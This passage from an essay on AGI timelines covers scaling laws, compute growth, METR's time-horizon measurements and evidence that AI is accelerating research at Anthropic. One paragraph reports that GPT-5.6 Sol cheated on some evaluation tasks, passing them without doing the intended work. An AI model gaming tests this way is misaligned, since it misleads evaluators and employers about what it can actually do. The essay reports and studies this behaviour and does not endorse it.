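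After these checks, an error in the theorem is very unlikely. Peer review is also meant to establish what the new ideas are and whether other mathematicians can use them, and that work has barely begun. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft explanation. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

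Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one idea he credits to Claude, a choice of length for a chain of steps called theta lifts. He also admits that he had not mastered some of the mathematics involved. So Claude did more than carry out his instructions, but the result does not show that it would have found the proof with a less expert partner or on its own.

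Days later, on 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The conjecture is that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently using arithmetic. Three independent checkers had accepted Anthropic's proof, but neither proof had a documented full review by mathematicians. The article also reports that several of the new results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers). If mathematicians confirm this and find the framework useful elsewhere, it will be better evidence of insight than any single proof, because a very large search can find a proof without producing a reusable idea.

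These results make it hard to maintain that current methods can never produce new knowledge, but they are weaker evidence of how often those methods do so. Companies announce the open problems that their systems solve and have little reason to list those on which they failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate as they can for FrontierMath. The systems also had two advantages that scientists often lack. Riemann, Erdős and Valiant had already decided what was worth proving, and the systems could use Lean to check whether they had succeeded.

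ARC Prize plans to test some of the remaining abilities with ARC-AGI-4, due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it is aimed at tasks that need new ideas. Such a test will be difficult to mark, because examiners who know every acceptable answer in advance are testing whether a system can rediscover an idea. To test for new ideas, they need some other way to recognise a good one.

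## Measured growth in computing power and in what AI can do

Most forecasts that AGI will arrive early extend a trend. The computing power used to train AI has grown so steadily that forecasters can project it a few years ahead with some confidence, and Sarma and colleagues count such trends among the informative inputs to a forecast. But nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. Measures of what AI systems can do are more direct evidence of how close AI is to AGI, though they are noisier and harder to interpret.

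### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as its developers add parameters, data or computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The loss, *L*, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising *e* to the power *L* gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

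The two fractions are power laws. Multiplying *N* by ten always divides the first by about 2.2, and multiplying *D* by ten always divides the second by about 1.9. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so ten times as much of both requires 100 times the computing power:

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative computing power | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
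| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 5.8 |

The first hundredfold increase reduces the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. The predicted loss never falls below 1.69, or a perplexity of 5.4, however much a developer spends, because text is partly unpredictable. This minimum is uncertain, since researchers at Epoch AI got 1.82 when they refitted the formula to the same data in 2024.

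These diminishing returns are weaker evidence against reaching AGI by scaling than they seem, because the loss is an average over all text, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on multiplying three-digit numbers, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. This useful skill lowers the model's loss by less than 0.0005. Memorising football results could lower it more. Nobody has found the loss at which a model can do a lawyer's job, so predicting exactly when the loss will reach 1.75 would not give a date for AGI.

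Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text, but prediction error remains a useful measure of pretraining. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretrained models had improved in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and proposed using perplexity to monitor the pace of development.

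### Growth in computing power and efficiency

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth into three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together, these two trends have allowed the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, or six times according to a more recent estimate.

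Multiplying the factors gives the growth of "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were more hardware:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten. With the higher estimate for algorithms, it would be about 22. Over four years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10,000 at the lower rate and more than 200,000 at the higher rate.

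The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. Researchers measure it by working out how much less computing power it now takes to match an old result, such as a certain accuracy on a set of photographs. This method cannot measure how much the same improvements help with work that no AI has yet done. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce exponential growth in ability, steady growth or something in between.

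### Chips, power, data and money

In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several resources would allow by 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Their central estimates were as follows:

| Limiting resource | Largest run by 2030 | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 45,000 |
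| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 |
| Delays in passing data between and within chips | 10³¹ | 500,000 |

Each estimate has a range of at least a factor of ten. Taken at face value, the estimates allow the fourfold yearly growth to continue for most of the decade. At that rate, a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be due in late 2029, about when power would become the tightest limit. A single site for such a run would need several gigawatts, as much as a large city, so developers may have to spread the run over several sites. The likely bottlenecks for chips are memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors.

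Data could run short sooner if developers relied only on writing. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and the last row of the scaling example would use almost half of that. The higher limit in the table also counts images and video. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by having models generate their own training data through practice. Their argument is most convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can discard the wrong answers.

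Money is the hardest limit to get around. If NVIDIA's revenue grew 2.5 times a year from its mid-2026 annual rate of $385 billion, as investment has in the past, it would reach about $15 trillion in four years, roughly half of current US GDP. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before 2030 unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

If investment levelled off while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their usual rates, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Measured in factors of ten, that is about 60% of the present pace. The slowdown could be worse if Erdil is right that finding better algorithms depends on large experiments.

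### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tries to measure ability on a scale that does not run out as quickly as a typical test. Its unit is the time that a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method has these steps:

1. Estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task. The tasks are mostly in software, and range from a few seconds to many hours.
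2. Have an AI agent attempt the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is logistic, and one can write it as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Take a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1. It should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 4 hours, 50% of those that take 16 hours and 11% of those that take 128. For 99% success, the task can take a person only about ten minutes. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that an employer could leave the model alone for two days, nor that the model itself works for 16 hours, since it often finishes much sooner.

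The human times are less exact than the curve makes them look. The blog emptysqua.re explains that METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The time for a task is the geometric mean over those who succeeded, so failed attempts do not lengthen it. If one person finished in two hours, another in eight and a third gave up, the task would count as four hours long. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR's sample of people was very small and biased.

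### From two seconds to a working week

The earlier figures below come from emptysqua.re, a Spanish report on METR's original study in Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), and Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
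| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months, although estimates have ranged from three to five.

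The longest horizon estimates became unreliable because METR ran short of hard tasks. Finding where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. A handful of extra successes among the 31 could roughly double a model's horizon. Lee reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

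A March follow-up by METR (2026) shows how much the result depends on details of the measurement. Excluding publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, although its high scores on those tasks appeared legitimate. Correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about a further 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

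GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure for a different reason: it cheated on some tasks, passing them without doing the work as intended. METR put its time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. An employer who wants the work done would naturally count cheating as failure. But that may understate what the model could have done without cheating, because a model that finds a shortcut stops trying to solve the task as intended.

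In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks by using much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. This is better evidence of continued fast progress than the spring figures because it is based on more long tasks.

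### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress by combining many existing tests. A single test is useful for only a short time, as models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it, often within two years of its release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins them into one scale with a statistical model in which each AI system has an ability *C* and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

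$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores. Epoch AI can compare two systems that took different tests, provided that other systems took both tests. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this scale, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Scores vary by subject. Astra scored 170 when Epoch AI counted only mathematics and 164 when it counted only software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

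Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the growth rate on a similar index at Anthropic nearly doubled after October 2025, although training compute did not grow faster. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

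The ECI agrees well with METR's time horizons. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. This agreement makes it less likely that the fast trend is a quirk of METR's tasks. But the two measures are not fully independent, because both rely on tasks that a computer can score, and developers train their models on such tasks.

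### Test tasks and real work

Witkin lists several ways METR's original tasks were easier than real work. A program could score all of them, none involved cooperating or competing with other agents, and mistakes rarely did lasting damage. At work, people often have to find out what the task is, and may still disagree about whether somebody did it well.

METR's new tasks partly test this. In one, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI. Six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, tried tasks that Epoch AI's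 staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

Using data from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the ECI give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how task length is measured. METR timed skilled people who were new to each problem, and an insider who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. That could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work.

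Naam also argues that progress at OpenAI is much slower than the charts imply, and the evidence for this is mixed. He estimates that the 80% horizon at the company grew slowly from June to October. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that from March to autumn, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in autumn than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in well under a year. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so neither comparison is exact. Agents may be becoming dependable more slowly than they are improving at work they sometimes get right.

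### An extrapolation to a month and a year of work

The arithmetic of extending METR's trend is short. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach a working month of 167 hours is

$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$$

and for a working year of 2,000 hours it is 7.0. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, gives these dates:

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
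|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year | July 2028 | April 2030 |

The unreliable starting point has a limited effect on the dates, because an error of a factor of two in the horizon moves each date by only one doubling time. Starting instead from Astra's one-week horizon in September 2026, taken as 40 hours, and using the latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives a one-month horizon in April 2027 and a one-year horizon in May 2028. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes, which is why the two columns are ten months apart for a month of work and 21 months apart for a year. The trend has so far been faster than METR expected. In March 2025, METR projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae reported.

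On the curve with a β of 1, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds two doublings to the wait, and raising it from 50% to 99% adds 6.6. AI would then complete tasks that take a person a working month with 99% reliability in about July 2029 at the faster rate and January 2032 at the slower one. If real work is 33 times as demanding as the tests, and stays so, that adds another five doublings, which would take between 20 months and three years. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the delay would be longer.

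A one-year horizon would show that an agent could complete half of a set of well-specified projects, mainly in software, that each take a person a year. That alone would not be AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including teaching, management and law, and nobody has measured a similar trend for most of those. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticised readers of the 2025 study for taking it as a forecast of AGI within five years.

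The horizon can also understate how much of a job an agent could do, because most jobs are not single year-long projects. A bookkeeper's year is mostly a series of tasks that take minutes or hours, so an agent with a one-week horizon might do much of the work if it were reliable enough and remembered what it had learned about the client. For such jobs, reliability and continual learning matter more than another doubling of the horizon.

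### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues that recent gains came from sources that developers can expand quickly only once.

Reinforcement learning improves models, but it teaches them far less per unit of computing power than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that training with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improved scores about as much as letting a model reason 100 times as long.

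Developers could make such increases while reinforcement learning used a tiny part of their computing power. Suppose it uses 1% of the computing power in a training run, and runs grow fourfold a year. If its share rises to half in the next year's run, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. The year after, it can grow at most eightfold, even if it takes up the whole run, and from then on only fourfold a year. Progress that came from the jump would slow even though total computing power kept growing as before.

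The other source is longer reasoning, which has a different drawback. Somebody has to pay for it every time the model does a task, whereas a developer pays for training only once. If agents complete longer tasks mainly by using much more computing power on each, they could become more expensive than the people they are meant to replace. Time horizons don't show this, because METR gives models a generous allowance of computing power.

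METR has tried to measure the cost directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This supports Ord's concern, although the human cost is a rough estimate, the models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and stronger models have appeared since.

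Epoch AI's main answer to worries about cost is that prices fall fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an analysis by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has dropped by an average factor of 13 a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. If an agent were too expensive to run when it first succeeded, its widespread use would then be delayed by a year or two.

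Falling prices are a good answer to the objection about reasoning but a weaker one to the objection about training, because they show that existing abilities become cheap, while Ord's point about reinforcement learning is that new abilities will take longer to appear. The working-week horizon of late 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but Ord did not predict one before 2027. If the doubling time is still close to four months at the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about when the easy gains run out. If it has returned to seven months, the dates in the right-hand column of the extrapolation will be the better guide.

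## How much AI already speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, AGI could arrive sooner whether the field lacks tools or understanding. AI systems can help engineers extend current methods, and they might help people find a missing idea. In the earlier example, one missing idea had a 2% chance of being discovered each year, so the median wait was about 34 years. If AI doubled that chance, the median wait would fall to about 17 years. Faster research might also offset the slowdown that Ord expects. But nearly all the evidence so far concerns engineers improving existing methods.

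### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

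Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

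That interval covers the statistical noise in one analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

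Ord argues that such a jump was to be expected, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If an index normally rises ten points a year and one large run adds five more, the index grows 1.5 times as fast that year, then returns to its usual rate the next. Allowing for this, Ord puts Anthropic's acceleration at about 1.4, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR had more important reasons for its conclusion than the test scores, but the scores were the only part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

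METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic's early scores were unusually low and it has been catching up. Another is that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The first explanation would matter for forecasts, because a company that is catching up can double its pace even if the world's best AI isn't improving any faster.

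Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

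The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour, but METR can do this kind of work only if companies give it access. The finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved faster seems fairly secure, but the "twice as fast" figure is less so.

### What Anthropic said about its own pace

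Anthropic has a formal reason to measure its acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which it must take further precautions. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company reaches it when two things are true:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

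In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

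Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is statistically meaningless. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

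Anthropic's estimates rose over the autumn. In September it still found no sustained doubling, and the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5. A later document, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Rodriguez reported on 1 December that Anthropic says in the latest filing for its public share sale that it has now crossed the threshold. The company bases this claim partly on what it expects from its next models, so the filing does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

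### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if all the code were as good as before, research would not go eight times as fast.

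Suppose that a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for running experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes

$$\frac{5}{8} + 5 \approx 5.6 \text{ days}$$

and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If the code took no time at all, the project would still take five days, so the speed-up could never exceed two.

Researchers can often do better than this by using cheap code to save other work. They might write a program that catches a faulty experiment before they spend a week running it. In July, METR (2026) published a note by Thomas Kwa that allows for such substitution. In his main model, if people used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of

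$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

A comment on Kwa's note uses the increase in code to test whether other work is a strict bottleneck. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time on each could at most double their output of both, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much code. Either researchers can partly substitute code for other work, or much of the extra code is padding or goes into ideas that fail. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

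More productive researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of AI:

$$\text{progress in software} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

"Software" here means better algorithms and training methods. "Research compute" is the computing power a company uses for experiments rather than for a model's final training. With 2.8 times the labour and the same research compute, software progress is 1.8 times as fast.

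Software is also only one source of better AI. In the figures that Genewein and colleagues give for the growth of effective compute, algorithms contribute about 45% of the total (measured in factors of ten), and more and cheaper hardware contributes the rest. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, the whole chain looks like this:

| What speeds up | Factor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's count |
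| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 8^0.5 |
| Software progress | 1.8 | 2.8^0.55 |
| Overall progress | 1.4 | 0.55 + 0.45 × 1.8 |

An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up progress by 40%. The exponents are rough, and Anthropic's engineers have had better models since the spring, but the example shows that a large change in daily work can have a modest effect on when AGI arrives.

The same arithmetic in reverse shows how surprising METR's estimate is. Overall progress would double only if software improved about 3.2 times as fast, which would require more than eight times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes slightly different assumptions and gets four to nine times the labour. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one then takes more work. She compares this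 to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls the guess very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But many things change at an AI company in a given month, so the timing by itself is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

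Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for faster software progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling labour alone makes software progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both labour and research compute makes it three times as fast. In the second case, labour accounts for only about 40% of the increase in speed. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, and he says this result does not depend on the exact formula.

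The distinction between AI's contribution and that of extra compute matters for forecasts, even if AI arguably deserves some credit for the compute because the company would have had less use for it otherwise. A company can run more copies of an AI researcher within minutes, but research compute requires chips and power, and spending on those cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Cotra notes that this is close to her own figure of ten. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

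There are good reasons for this caution. In METR's first controlled experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how much the tools help them. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

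In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat its experiment with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of the tasks without AI (METR, 2026). Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. Surveys have therefore become more important, but they are also harder to check against experiments. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

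### What AI can do without a person

Most of the acceleration that METR found comes from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads shows that Claude did almost none of the research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A quarter of the work also need not produce a quarter of the progress, because Claude may have led the routine projects while people made most of the important discoveries.

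In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its agents succeed on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, which fits that description only loosely. The company next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

Naam considers such data from inside companies a better guide than any benchmark. He estimates that agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. A smaller gain is more plausible, since a researcher can give an agent dozens of short tasks a day, check the results and discard the failures. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so his figures do not directly contradict METR's. But they are a reason to be cautious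 about assuming that every leading company has accelerated as much.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

If the pace of AI research rises once and then stays constant, the effect on when AGI arrives is limited. If AGI were ten years away at the old pace, it would be five years away at twice the pace and about seven at 1.4 times. The effect is much larger if each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

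Suppose a gain in AI ability that used to take two years now takes one. If each gain doubles the pace of progress, the next equal gain will take six months and the one after it three, so any number of gains would fit into the next two years. But if each gain only offsets the growing difficulty of finding another, every gain will take a year and progress will stay at twice its old pace.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that better AI adds much more labour than he had realised. He changed his mind less about how far labour can increase total effort when computing power stays fixed. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that limited computing power would hold progress back almost immediately,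 but it could still become the main limit later. Some algorithms may work only in very large training runs, so extra researchers would have to wait for the hardware.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the report. But METR measured only one change of pace over one year, too short a record to show whether the pace will double again.

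### Improving a method and finding a new one

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and most of the work it describes improves methods that researchers already use. This kind of progress matters if current methods are enough for AGI, but if AGI needs a new basic idea, improving those methods faster could produce AI systems that are better at programming and mathematics without helping researchers find that idea.

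AI could help find the idea by making it easier to test many candidates. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the team had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. This helps if somebody has already thought of the right idea, or something close to it, but nobody has had time to try it. The transformer was partly such a case, since its central mechanism, attention, had been in use for about three years before researchers built a network that relied on it almost entirely.

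Testing more ideas helps much less if all the candidates are variations on the same wrong approach. A comment on Kwa's note describes something similar in product development, where AI lets a team test more ideas at lower cost but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Compute also limits the search. A small experiment can show in a day that a change makes training 5% more efficient, but an unfamiliar method may look worse than the old one until someone has refined it for months and tried it at full scale.

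The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence that AI can contribute new ideas too. Rodriguez notes METR's point that AI's scores on mathematical tests have not accelerated much, even as AI has helped to solve problems that had been open for decades. An index of test scores could therefore miss progress in original work. But a computer can check whether a proof is correct, while finding out whether a new theory of learning leads to AGI may take years of experiments.

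## How earlier breakthroughs looked shortly before they came

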